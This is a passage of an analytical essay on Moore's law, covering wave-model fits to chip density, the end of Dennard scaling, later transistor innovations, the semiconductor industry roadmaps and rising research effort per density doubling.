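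The two exponentials fitted poorly in places. All the chips from 1999 onward were denser than the line predicted, and an error in one year tended to continue into the next. Burg and Ausubel therefore turned to logistic waves. Both wave models scored better than the exponentials on the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which penalizes extra parameters most heavily when there are few data points. Lower scores are better. Each parameter count in the table is the number of levels, rates and dates the model has to estimate.

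| Model | Parameters | Typical error (root mean square) | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials in sequence | 5 | 0.071 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | 6 | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 18 | 0.008 | −46 |

Under the usual reading of the score, a 14-point gap favors the better model by about 1,100 to 1, and a 6-point gap by about 20 to 1. In the six-wave version, density grew rapidly during only about two-thirds of the period. The 1970s bend appears as a longer wait between waves, with the first two midpoints six years apart and the later ones eight to eleven years apart.

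These odds overstate the evidence for six waves. The data include at most one chip a year, which leaves about three points for each of the 18 parameters. The AICc allows for that, but it also assumes that the errors are independent. Burg and Ausubel report that the exponentials' errors failed a test of independence, and they report no such test for the waves. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting and answer that the six-wave model has far smaller errors and that they estimated the timing of the waves directly from the data. But adding parameters reduces the errors anyway, and estimating the timing from the data is itself part of the fitting.

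The comparison also left out some obvious alternatives, such as a third exponential starting in the late 1990s, when density rose above the second. Adding it might have removed much of the misfit with only a few more parameters. The waves scored better than an exponential with one break, but that doesn't show that density grew in S-curves.

Some of the published numbers are also unreliable. Three of the eight fitted ceilings fall outside their confidence intervals. For the last of the six waves, the table gives a ceiling of 9.95 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The 9.95 is probably a misprint for 6.95, since it would put the ceiling a thousand times higher.

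Memory chips provide further evidence that the flat stretches may be specific to Intel. In the six-wave fit, density barely grows in the mid-1980s, but according to Mollick, memory makers typically quadrupled chip capacity every two to three years during this period. Some of that growth came from making the chips larger rather than denser, but it was fast enough to make an industry-wide pause in density growth unlikely. Burg and Ausubel suggest that the pauses occur because a company needs time to earn back its spending on one generation before paying for the next.

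Burg and Ausubel then looked for inventions that could explain the waves. They link the first to the planar transistor, the second to MOS transistors, the third to silicon gates and, more tentatively, the sixth to chip printing with deep-ultraviolet lasers. The dates fit loosely. Intel's first silicon-gate microprocessor appeared in 1971, around the middle of the second wave, but the fitted third wave didn't begin to climb until about 1976. They place the Intel 80486 processor of 1989 in the fifth wave, which began around 1997, although the processor came out just as the fourth was starting. Anyone who can choose among many inventions and allow delays of several years could find matches for almost any set of waves. A stronger test would date the important inventions first, without looking at the density curve, and then check whether density rose soon after each one.

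## Transistor innovations after Dennard scaling ended

Moore's 1975 forecast relied on circuit lines getting finer, and for decades they did. Until the early 2000s, finer lines also made transistors faster and more energy-efficient, gains that a component count doesn't measure. Those gains then slowed abruptly, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. In the same years, new materials and transistor shapes arrived one after another. This looks like a clear case of succession, though how clear depends partly on which trend one plots.

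### A shrink by a factor of 1.4

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues calculated the effects of reducing all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic for a factor of 1.4, the usual step between chip generations. A transistor that is 1.4 times smaller in each direction takes up about half the area, so almost twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance, the charge it holds at a given voltage, falls by a factor of 1.4, and it switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The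 heat that a chip has to shed is then:

power per unit area = transistors per unit area × energy per switch × clock speed = 1.96 × 0.364 × 1.4 = 1.0

The new chip has twice as many transistors and runs 40 percent faster, yet it gives off no more heat per square millimeter than the old one. The table shows how much the heat output depends on voltage.

| | Before | After a shrink by 1.4, voltage also lowered | After the same shrink, voltage unchanged |
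|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Clock speed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1.0 | 1.96 |

At a fixed voltage, heat per unit area doubles with each transistor generation. It still rises by 40 percent if designers keep the clock speed the same.

Chip makers lowered the voltage in this way for only about a decade. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, recounts that manufacturers adopted complementary (CMOS) circuits in the 1980s, which draw current mainly while switching. This cut a processor's power about tenfold, enough for the supply voltage to stay at 5 volts for four generations. From the mid-1990s the voltage fell in step with feature size, to about 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometer generation. (Chip makers name each generation after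 a length, but the recent names no longer match any particular dimension on the chip.) Power per unit area still rose about 30-fold, mainly because designers roughly doubled the clock speed each generation instead of raising it by 40 percent.

### Why voltage and insulation stopped shrinking

The threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, must fall along with the supply voltage, or the transistor becomes slow. But even when a transistor is off, heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the channel, and a lower threshold lets exponentially more of them through. At room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold raises this leakage by up to a factor of ten. Dividing a threshold of 300 millivolts by 1.4, for example, lowers it by 86 millivolts and can increase the leakage as much as 27-fold.

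This limit depends on temperature, not size, so smaller transistors do not relax it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard had noted the problem in his original paper. Once leakage became a large part of the power budget, designers stopped lowering the threshold voltage with each generation and chose the value that minimized total power. At that minimum, leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power. Supply voltages settled near 1 volt. If they had kept falling in step with feature size, the 45-nanometer generation would have run on about 0.45 volts.

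The insulation under the gate reached its limit at about the same time. In *The High-k Solution* (2007), Bohr, Chau and colleagues, who worked at Intel, describe how the company had thinned this layer of silicon dioxide about tenfold since the mid-1990s. By the 90-nanometer generation of 2003, it was 1.2 nanometers thick, or about five atoms. Electrons can leak through a layer this thin by quantum tunneling. This leakage first appeared in chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as strong two years later. Intel kept the same thickness in the next generation.

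Sources date the end of Dennard scaling differently, partly because they refer to different events. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage began to level off at the 180-nanometer generation in the fastest processors and at 130 nanometers in others, or about 1999 to 2001. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 2007, by which time clock speeds had stopped rising. The abstract of Bohr's *Moore's Law in the innovation era* (2011) gives the early 1990s. That is hard to reconcile with supply voltage only beginning to fall in the mid-1990s, and it may be a slip for the early 2000s.

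The Shape of Code also fitted trends to the energy a transistor uses per switch. The fits imply that this energy halved every 1.3 years at first and every 3.2 years later. If a generation lasts two years, Dennard's rules predict a halving time of about 1.4 years, and shrinking at a fixed voltage predicts about four. The slowdown is therefore roughly what the loss of voltage scaling would cause.

### Strained silicon and high-k metal gates

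By the mid-2000s, transistor gates were shortening more slowly, which threatened the growth in current and speed. Chip makers responded with strained silicon, stretching or compressing the crystal so that charge moves through it more easily. A strained transistor carries more current than an unstrained one of the same size. It can also be narrower and carry the same current, so strain helped density too.

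The next change was to the insulation, which was five atoms thick. Engineers use a constant, k, to measure how well a material concentrates an electric field. A material with a higher k than silicon dioxide can be thick enough to block electrons and still let the gate control the channel.

Chip makers saw the limit coming in the mid-1990s and started research programs, but for two years every insulating material Intel tried worked poorly because charge became trapped at uneven surfaces. Intel solved this by building the insulating layer one sheet of atoms at a time. The new transistors then needed too much voltage to turn on and carried current sluggishly. The silicon gate above the insulation caused both problems, so Intel replaced it with a metal one. It had good transistors by mid-2003 and began volume production at 45 nanometers in the second half of 2007.

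Intel claimed that its new transistors carried over 20 percent more current when switched on and leaked less than a fifth as much as before between the two ends of the channel (Semiconductor Today, 2007). Machine Design's *Plugging leaky nanocircuits* (2007) reported that leakage through the insulation fell more than tenfold.

This sequence fits input substitution well. Companies moved research money to the successor years before the old layer stopped working. The successor still missed a generation, but density kept growing in the meantime because other dimensions could still shrink.

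### Fins and extreme ultraviolet light

In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. As the channel gets shorter, that control weakens and current leaks even when the transistor is off. The FinFET turns the channel into an upright fin and wraps the gate around three sides. Researchers had described the design by 2000, but Intel first put it into production in 2012, at 22 nanometers. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, adopted it at 16 nanometers.

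Lower leakage let chip makers reduce supply voltage a little further, after about a decade with almost no change. An upright channel also takes up less of the chip's surface. Holt (2016), then Intel's head of manufacturing, reported in *Moore's Law* that the company's second version, at 14 nanometers, carried 15 percent more current than the 22-nanometer version in one of the two transistor types and 41 percent more in the other. The distance between fins shrank by the usual factor of 0.7, to 42 nanometers.

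Printing the patterns became a separate problem. Chip makers project light through a mask to print them. The closest line spacing that one exposure can print is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The best tools using 193-nanometer ultraviolet light have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a spacing of about 71 nanometers. These tools stopped improving in 2012. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5-nanometer light and an aperture of 0.33, which gives a spacing of about 20 nanometers.

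The industry originally forecast EUV for the 65-nanometer generation of the mid-2000s, but it entered volume production in 2019, more than a decade late. Meanwhile, chip makers split each dense pattern among several exposures or used the edges of one pattern as a guide for a finer one. These techniques reduced the spacing to a half or a quarter of what one exposure could print, but each extra step added to the cost. The manufacturing cost of a given area of chip rose by about 15 percent per generation from 130 to 22 nanometers, and by 30 to 35 percent per generation after that. The additional exposures probably account for most of the difference, so EUV's delay is easier to see in the cost of chips than in their density.

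### Shorter cells, gate-all-around transistors and backside power

Designers assemble most logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. Cells in a set have the same height, and their width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. When gate pitch became hard to reduce, engineers made the cells shorter, for instance by putting electrical contacts on top of the gates instead of beside them. This happened in many small steps, so it has no single starting date.

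TSMC's 3-nanometer generation gives a rough idea of the gain from design changes that shrink logic. Gwennap, in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait*, reported that TSMC expected logic to become 1.6 times as dense as in the previous generation, and memory less than 1.3 times. The expected multiple for logic was therefore at least 23 percent larger than for memory, whose cells have their own layout and do not benefit from those design changes.

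FinFETs also reached a limit. The width of etched fins varies by about 0.6 nanometers, according to Victor Moroz of the software company Synopsys, whom Lammers quotes in Semiconductor Digest's coverage of the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting. If manufacturers aim for fins thinner than about 5.5 nanometers, some come out thin enough to collapse. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of flat sheets with the gate on all four sides of each sheet. Manufacturers grow the sheets layer by layer, which keeps the variation in thickness below 0.2 nanometers.

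TSMC adopted this design for its 2-nanometer generation, N2, and scheduled volume production for the second half of 2025. According to TSMC figures reported by Koch and Patel (2025) in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, N2 offers 15 percent more speed or 30 percent less power, and just over 1.15 times the density.

The latest addition is backside power delivery, which moves the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. On the front, they take up space that signal wires could use. Intel introduced it with its 18A generation, planned for 2025, while TSMC left it out of its N2 generation. Its effect on density is clearest in research on future chips. In an experimental design from imec, a Belgian research center that works with the major chip makers, putting power and contacts on the back reduced the height of a cell from five wiring tracks to four, which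 would make logic 1.25 times as dense.

### Which trend lines broke

Several measures that had improved together in the 1990s separated in the following decade.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Logic transistors per unit area | Doubled about every 1.5 years, mid-1990s to early 2000s | Doubled nearly every 2 years until about 2019, then more slowly |
| Clock speed | Roughly doubled each generation until the early 2000s | Little change since the mid-2000s |
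| Supply voltage | 5 volts to about 1.3 volts, mid-1990s to early 2000s | Just under 1 volt by 2019 |
| On-chip memory density | Doubled about every 3 years in the 2010s | Up 19 percent from TSMC's 5-nanometer to its 2-nanometer generation |
| Cost per transistor | Halved about every 2.8 years, 1971 to 2015 | Falling more slowly, and possibly no longer falling |

The trend in clock speed broke most visibly. In 2004 Intel canceled two processor designs, Tejas and Jayhawk, after power density became too high, and the industry turned to putting several processor cores on each chip. According to a rule of thumb from Intel's Fred Pollack, a single core's performance grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the area makes it only about 1.4 times as fast. Using the added area for a second core instead can double the work done if the task divides neatly. Two cores running at half speed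 and lower voltage can also match one fast core while using much less power. This is why the throughput scores that Coyle and Hampton studied kept improving for a decade after single-task scores slowed.

On-chip memory kept shrinking at the same pace as logic for longer, then nearly stopped. According to Lammers, TSMC fits 38.1 megabits into a square millimeter at N2, compared with 32 at N5, its 5-nanometer generation from about five years earlier. At that rate, density would take about 20 years to double. Memory occupies a large part of many processors, so a chip with a lot of it shrinks much less than the logic figures suggest.

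Cost per transistor is harder to judge. Holt calculated it as cost per unit area multiplied by the area per transistor, and argued that unusually large density gains had offset the rising cost of each wafer. That was plausible in 2016, though Holt was defending his own company's investment plans. If the cost of a given area rises by 30 to 35 percent while density doubles, cost per transistor still falls by about a third. A density gain of 1.6 would reduce the fall to between 16 and 19 percent, and a gain of 1.15 would raise cost per transistor by 13 to 17 percent. These last figures assume costs kept rising at the earlier pace, which TSMC's presentations do not confirm.

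### How much the new drivers contributed

The number of transistors per chip followed a straight trend line, doubling about every two years throughout, even though the growth rate of density, one of its main drivers, changed at least twice. Before the mid-1990s, density doubled roughly every three years, and larger chips made up the difference. Density then doubled about every year and a half for several years, partly because the industry deliberately shortened the interval between generations, and nearly every two years after that.

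From 1995 to 2000, the spacing of printed patterns shrank by a factor of about 0.62 every two years, enough on its own to increase density 2.6-fold, or 1.4 doublings. In the 2010s, the factor was about 0.8, enough for 0.64 of a doubling. Logic density still nearly doubled every two years because FinFETs, strained silicon and better cell layouts contributed up to 0.36 of a doubling, offsetting about half of the loss from slower shrinking. By about 2019, such changes had made logic nearly three times as dense as finer patterns alone would have.

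This is good evidence of succession, but succession is only part of the explanation. Many of the innovations removed obstacles to shrinking transistors and did not replace shrinking as a source of growth. The high-k gate, for instance, let transistors keep getting smaller but added little density of its own. Most of the growth in density still came from finer lines, helped by a series of such fixes.

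The timing also supports input substitution. CMOS dates from 1963, but chip makers adopted it widely only when power became a crisis in the 1980s. They took at least 12 years to adopt the FinFET. Koch and Patel note that researchers have long expected to replace silicon channels with materials only a few atoms thick, because theory suggested that silicon gates shorter than 10 nanometers would leak too much. Intel then demonstrated a working silicon transistor with a 6-nanometer gate. Koch and Patel expect this to delay the new materials, since manufacturers avoid a risky change while the old method can still improve. Many successors seem to arrive on time partly because they already exist in the laboratory. EUV is the exception, because it wasn't ready when chip makers needed it.

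### Slower density gains and a new way of counting

Density growth has slowed since about 2020. TSMC's 3-nanometer chips came three years after its 5-nanometer ones, and their logic cells were 1.6 times as dense, which amounts to a doubling every 4.4 years. TSMC quoted a gain of only 1.15 times for its 2-nanometer process, N2, but the two figures probably aren't comparable because the N2 figure isn't limited to logic cells.

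Imec expects the slower pace to continue. The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives the gate pitch and cell height that imec projects for each generation. The gains in the last column are based on the product of the two, which is the basic area of a cell and a common proxy for logic density.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Pitch × height (nm²) | Density gain |
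|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Current | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.26 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 1.23 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 1.25 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 1.38 |

Real chips are already less dense than imec's figures. The densest version of Intel's 18A has a gate pitch of 50 nanometers and a cell height of 160 nanometers, so its basic cell area is about 26 percent larger than that of imec's N2.

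Over the whole roadmap, logic becomes 3.25 times as dense in about 13 years, or one doubling every seven to eight years. In a breakdown like Moore's from 1975, halving the number of wiring tracks in a cell from six to three provides a full doubling, packing the tracks closer together adds 0.4 of a doubling, and the smaller gate pitch adds only 0.3.

Most of the reduction in tracks depends on a new design, the complementary FET (CFET), which puts one type of transistor on top of the other instead of beside it. Imec expects CFETs from about 2033. Koch and Patel estimate that stacking gives a gain of about 1.5 times, which is close to the total gain in imec's roadmap over the two generations from A10 to A5.

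Tom's Hardware describes the roadmap as a redefinition of Moore's law because it measures progress by the size of cells instead of transistors. That seems fair, since Moore counted components on a chip, and a shorter cell fits more of them just as a smaller transistor does. The meaning of "generation" has changed more. Geoff Yeap, who led the development of N2, told the 2024 meeting that N2 met all the targets of a full generation, whereas Gwennap, writing about the generation before it, still took the usual gain in density to be a doubling. A chart with one point per generation would hide this change, and so would a chart of transistors per package, since manufacturers can join several chips in one package without making any of them denser.

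The stacked transistors that the roadmap relies on are at an early stage. At the 2024 meeting, TSMC showed a working stacked-transistor inverter, one of the simplest logic circuits. Intel needed about four years to take its high-k transistors from the laboratory to volume production, and imec's date leaves about eight for stacked transistors to do the same. Heat will be harder to manage than it was then, because stacking puts more transistors over each square millimeter and, without the falling voltages of Dennard scaling, each added layer brings more heat.

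## The semiconductor roadmap as a self-fulfilling forecast

Part of the speed-up in transistor density in the late 1990s was deliberate. From 1992 to 2016, chip makers and their suppliers drew up joint schedules, called roadmaps, of the line widths they expected to reach and when. If companies aimed for these line widths because they were in the roadmaps, then Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the trend line was straight partly because the industry had planned for it to be.

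### Why everyone needs the same date

A chip maker cannot start a new generation of chips alone. It needs tools that print finer lines, coatings that react to the tools' light, masks, measuring equipment, design software, and customers with products ready for the new chips. Other companies supply most of these, and each loses money if it is ready too early or too late. For example, a finished printing tool earns nothing until someone has a coating that works with it.

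Suppose a generation depends on ten such pieces, and each has a 90 percent chance of being ready by a certain date. If the chances are independent, all ten will be ready by then about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The generation has to wait for the slowest piece, so extra work on the other nine doesn't make it arrive sooner. With a shared schedule, companies can see early which piece is likely to be late and move people and money to it.

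The schedule has to reach far ahead because a new technology needs about ten years of laboratory research and then about five more before factories can use it. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports this estimate from a talk by Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap while he directed technology strategy at Intel. Extra money hardly shortens the process, but an early start costs little. Gargini added that the whole industry has to settle on one solution, since equipment makers cannot develop a separate set of tools for every idea.

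Competition keeps companies to the roadmap's date. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, points out that a company gains no advantage by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, and may lose heavily if they don't. Each company therefore keeps to the pace for as long as it expects the others to. An interval of two years, or of three, can sustain itself if everyone expects it. Physics and budgets limit which intervals are possible, but expectations can determine which of those the industry follows.

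Moore came to call his own forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview by Gibbs for Scientific American, he explained, "People know they have to stay on that curve to remain competitive." He also said that each company tried to get ahead of the curve, so the forecast worked more as a minimum than as a target to hit exactly.

### Japanese memory chips and the first roadmaps

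Mollick traces this pressure to the years around 1980, before any roadmap existed. Until then, few companies made compatible chips, and if several of them ran late, the whole generation came late. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's government brought five electronics companies together in a research program and paid 40 percent of its cost. The effect showed in the next generation of memory chips, which stored 64 kilobits. Most American companies tried to introduce methods intended for the generation after that and ran into unexpected problems. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

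Companies now lost their customers if they fell behind, which they also risked by trying to jump ahead. Mollick concludes that international competition kept the pace regular when American companies alone might have let it slip. His argument is plausible but rests mostly on one generation of one product. He also attributes the law's accuracy partly to the looseness of Moore's 1975 forecast, which let people adopt the actual doubling time of memory chips as Moore's law after the fact.

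Moore doubted that anyone had planned a business around that forecast at first, but he told Gibbs that the curve later greatly helped Japanese companies by showing them where the industry was going.

American companies responded in 1987 with SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Spencer, who ran SEMATECH, and Seidel, who led one of the roadmap's working groups, describe the planning in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004). About 20 planners began with workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 a government-sponsored workshop called MicroTech 2000 proposed reaching 0.12-micrometer lines by 2000, about one generation ahead of the usual forecasts. Many in the industry thought this possible but doubted it would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose technology committee Moore chaired, took over the work and in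 1992 gathered about 200 specialists to draw up a 15-year roadmap.

The 1992 roadmap reversed Moore's 1975 breakdown. Its planners started from the historical trend and assigned each driver a share of it. They expected memory chips to grow from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007, which is ten doublings. Finer lines would provide 4.6 of them and larger chips 2.9, which left 2.4 for better designs.

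In the 1994 edition, the planners assumed that complexity would keep quadrupling every three years until 2010. Many experts doubted this, but the planners kept the assumption because, according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon".

Later editions showed where the trend line was at risk by coloring a target red when nobody knew how to manufacture it. Engineers called the point where the red began the "red brick wall". ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, & Structures* (1999), for example, identified the gate and its insulation as the most pressing problem in shrinking transistors to 100 nanometers and below. Intel was already working on this, but the warning gave suppliers and smaller companies years of notice.

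After 1997 the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with sponsors in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. That series ended in 2016. Its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, is a project of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, and covers whole computing systems as well as chips. By then the industry probably had less need for a common schedule, because by McLellan's count only four companies still built the most advanced factories for chips other than memory.

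### Whether the pace followed the plan

The speed-up of the late 1990s is the best test, because the pace changed and the plans have dates. The table compares three plans with what happened. Each step is roughly a 0.7-fold reduction, which is how ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defines a generation.

| Line width (micrometers) | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | 1992 roadmap | 1994 roadmap | In production |
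|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 | About 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.18 | 1998 | 2001 | 2001 | About 1999 |
| 0.12 or 0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2004 | About 2001 |
| 0.10 (later 0.09) | | 2007 | 2007 | 2003 |
| 0.07 (later 0.065) | | | 2010 | Mid-2000s |

Flamm credits SEMATECH with much of the change. In 1992, under Spencer, it set a goal of cutting the interval between generations from three years to two. The 0.25-micrometer generation then arrived a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap forecast, and the 1997 edition adopted the two-year interval for later generations. Flamm helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies while he was at the Defense Department, so he is not a neutral observer. He acknowledges that growing global competition also pushed companies to move faster.

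SEMATECH's internal goal and the MicroTech 2000 plan both came before the change, and the plan's dates for the later generations turned out to be only about a year too early. The official roadmap came after the change, because its planners kept the three-year interval until the industry had already beaten it. The planners wrote about the interval as observers, describing in the 2000 edition of the ITRS a trend in the length of the cycle that they had "first identified" while preparing the 1998 and 1999 editions.

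The later editions fit even less well with the idea that the roadmap set the pace. Flamm reports that they kept forecasting a return to three-year intervals, and that there were repeated calls to slow down so that companies could earn more from each generation. The industry stayed on two-year intervals anyway, so companies seem to have followed one another more than the roadmap.

The planned mix of drivers didn't come about either. The roadmaps projected finer lines every three years and memory chips growing to 1,000 square millimeters. Finer lines came every two years instead, and memory chips never got close to that size. The 16-gigabit memory chips due in 2007 took about another decade to reach the market.

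Flamm's price data give a sense of how much the speed-up mattered. He found that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. The annual decline for DRAM went from 8 to 53 percent. But the prices of diodes and other simple parts, which do not need the finest lines, also went from rising 4 percent a year to falling 9 percent. Something besides the shorter interval must have been pushing prices down across the industry.

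Flamm attributes about half of the fall in microprocessor prices to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter interval between generations. The upper figure is a third because a two-year interval fits three generations into six years, while a three-year interval fits only two. The shorter interval therefore accounts for 8 to 17 percent of the price decline. Flamm considers this an underestimate, because finer lines also made chips faster, but he still calls the effect "significant but not predominant". That share covers the whole speed-up, so the roadmap's own part must be smaller, unless the speed-up would not have happened without it.

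### Older trends, physical limits and Intel's delay

The most obvious objection is that the trend is older than the roadmap. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents a broader version of this argument from Walden Rhines, a longtime chip executive, who says the inflation-adjusted cost of a switch has fallen by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the total number ever made, from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. If so, the trend can be explained without a self-fulfilling forecast. But as in the model by McNerney and colleagues, the yearly decline is steady only if activity grows steadily, and a shared schedule could help sustain that growth.

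Physical limits can also make a company miss a target it has strong reasons to meet. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and his associates at Intel promoted Moore's law and set up the roadmaps because Intel depended on other companies for its materials and equipment. Intel therefore had a strong interest in keeping to the schedule. Yet its 10-nanometer generation, planned for about 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. Intel had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, well above the usual doubling, partly to make up for the longer interval between generations. This attempt to stay on the trend line probably made the delay worse. Without EUV tools, Intel needed several exposures for each of the finest layers, and too many chips came out defective.

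The industry's line bent less than Intel's because TSMC started volume production of a comparable generation in 2018. A rival took the place of the company that fell behind, as Mollick's account would predict. The trend therefore depended on several capable companies, and their number was shrinking.

Shared goals have also failed to produce successor technologies when the industry wanted them. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, studied the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which the industry created to find a replacement for the CMOS transistor. After more than a decade, the participating companies, universities and government agencies had not found one. The long delay of EUV is another example.

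Finally, the planners may simply have forecast well. The working groups consisted largely of engineers from the companies that would do the work, so they knew what was in the laboratories. Spencer and Seidel say that SEMATECH organized its programs around the roadmap and that the government used it to set research priorities. This shows that the roadmap influenced budgets, but not that it made generations arrive sooner.

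### Telling a cause from a good forecast

If companies were treating the roadmap as a target, we would expect them to spend more whenever progress slipped and seldom to get far ahead. They did get ahead of the 1994 roadmap, and the planners changed the schedule to match. Without internal records, it is harder to check whether companies spent more after falling behind. The most direct evidence would be documents showing that an equipment maker hurried a tool, or held back a finished one, because of a date in the roadmap.

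If the roadmap mattered, progress should have become less regular after the ITRS ended in 2016, and progress in similar industries without a roadmap should be less regular than in chips. Growth in logic density slowed after about 2019, but rising costs and physical limits explain that at least as well. Tools also take 10 to 15 years to develop, so companies were still using ones they had planned while the ITRS existed.

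The roadmaps cover only about 24 years of a trend that began in 1959. Even if one counts the informal pressure to keep up with Moore's law from about 1980, the first 20 years need another explanation. Within the period it covers, the idea of a self-fulfilling forecast best explains why dozens of companies were ready for each generation at about the same time, and why none slowed down when a slower pace would have been more profitable for all of them. It explains much less about why a two-year pace was achievable. That depended on a supply of new methods, which took more and more researchers to find.

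## Rising research effort behind steady trends: chips and United States income

Chip density doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, but companies needed more and more researchers to keep up that pace. The trend line shows what the research achieved, not how much of it there was. Economists separate the two with an identity:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

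Research effort is the number of researchers at work, and research productivity is annual percentage growth divided by that number. If 100 researchers raise some measure by 30 percent a year, each contributes 0.3 of a percentage point. If the same growth later takes 1,800 researchers, each contributes less than 0.02 of a point, an eighteenth as much. The line on a log plot stays straight because the growth rate has not changed.

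### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this identity to Moore's law. Companies publish what they spend on research and development but not how many people work on making chips denser, so Bloom and colleagues measured research effort from spending. They collected the research spending of more than 35 multinational companies and used patents to estimate how much of it concerned chips at companies that also did other things. Then they divided each year's spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of "effective researchers", meaning how many skilled people the money could have hired.

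By this count, doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, or doubled every two years. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) puts the implied fall in research productivity at 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the number of researchers has to double in the same time to keep density growing at the same pace.

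Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. When growth is constant, productivity calculated this way falls exactly as fast as the number of researchers rises, so the evidence for the fall is the rise in effort. The calculation can't show why effort rose. Companies may have hired more researchers because chip density was getting harder to improve, or they may have hired them for other reasons and gained little.

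If research effort rose because progress became harder, the straight trend line depended on continued hiring. On these figures, research productivity fell by about 13 percent with each doubling of density. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take about 15 percent longer than the last. If the first took two years, the sixth would take about four. Growth in density would have slowed even without cuts to research or a hard limit on any technology.

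This fits input substitution at a time when good options are growing scarce. It also partly supports the explanation based on one steadily growing input, because the number of effective researchers doubled roughly every decade. But that explanation doesn't account for the growth in research effort.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, in medicine and across individual companies. For the economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review that compares their results with other evidence, also concludes that technological improvement has generally taken more and more research.

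### Disputes over counting and over the yardstick

A critic on the blog Nintil questions which companies belong in the count of semiconductor research effort. Intel's spending dominates the data. The equipment makers combined come next, followed by Qualcomm, Analog Devices, Broadcom and TSMC. These companies do very different work, and the critic doubts that Broadcom or Analog Devices ever made a chip that set a density record. He also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research, rather than ideas becoming harder to find.

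Including the wrong companies affects the result only if their share of the spending changed. If half of the spending was irrelevant throughout, the number of researchers was half as large in every year but still rose 18-fold. If all of the spending was relevant in 1971 but only half was by the end, the number rose ninefold and research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. If only a quarter was relevant by the end, productivity fell by about 3.5 percent a year. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but research effort was constant only if irrelevant spending accounts for almost the whole increase.

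It is harder to rule out that companies got worse at research. TSMC spent far less than Intel in these data, yet it was ahead of Intel by 2018. The comparison is not quite fair, because Intel's research budget also paid for designing processors, which TSMC leaves to its customers. Either way, the industry had to spend more to stay on the trend line.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the use of exponential growth as the baseline. By its count, chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. It argues that needing 25 times as many researchers (slightly more than the published figure) to double such an enormous number is unsurprising. On those figures, each researcher now adds over a million times as many transistors per unit area as a researcher did then.

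This is a fair objection to the word "harder", since a smaller percentage gain can be a much larger absolute one. But it does not affect the question of why the line stays straight, because keeping percentage growth constant still took far more people.

### Two percent a year

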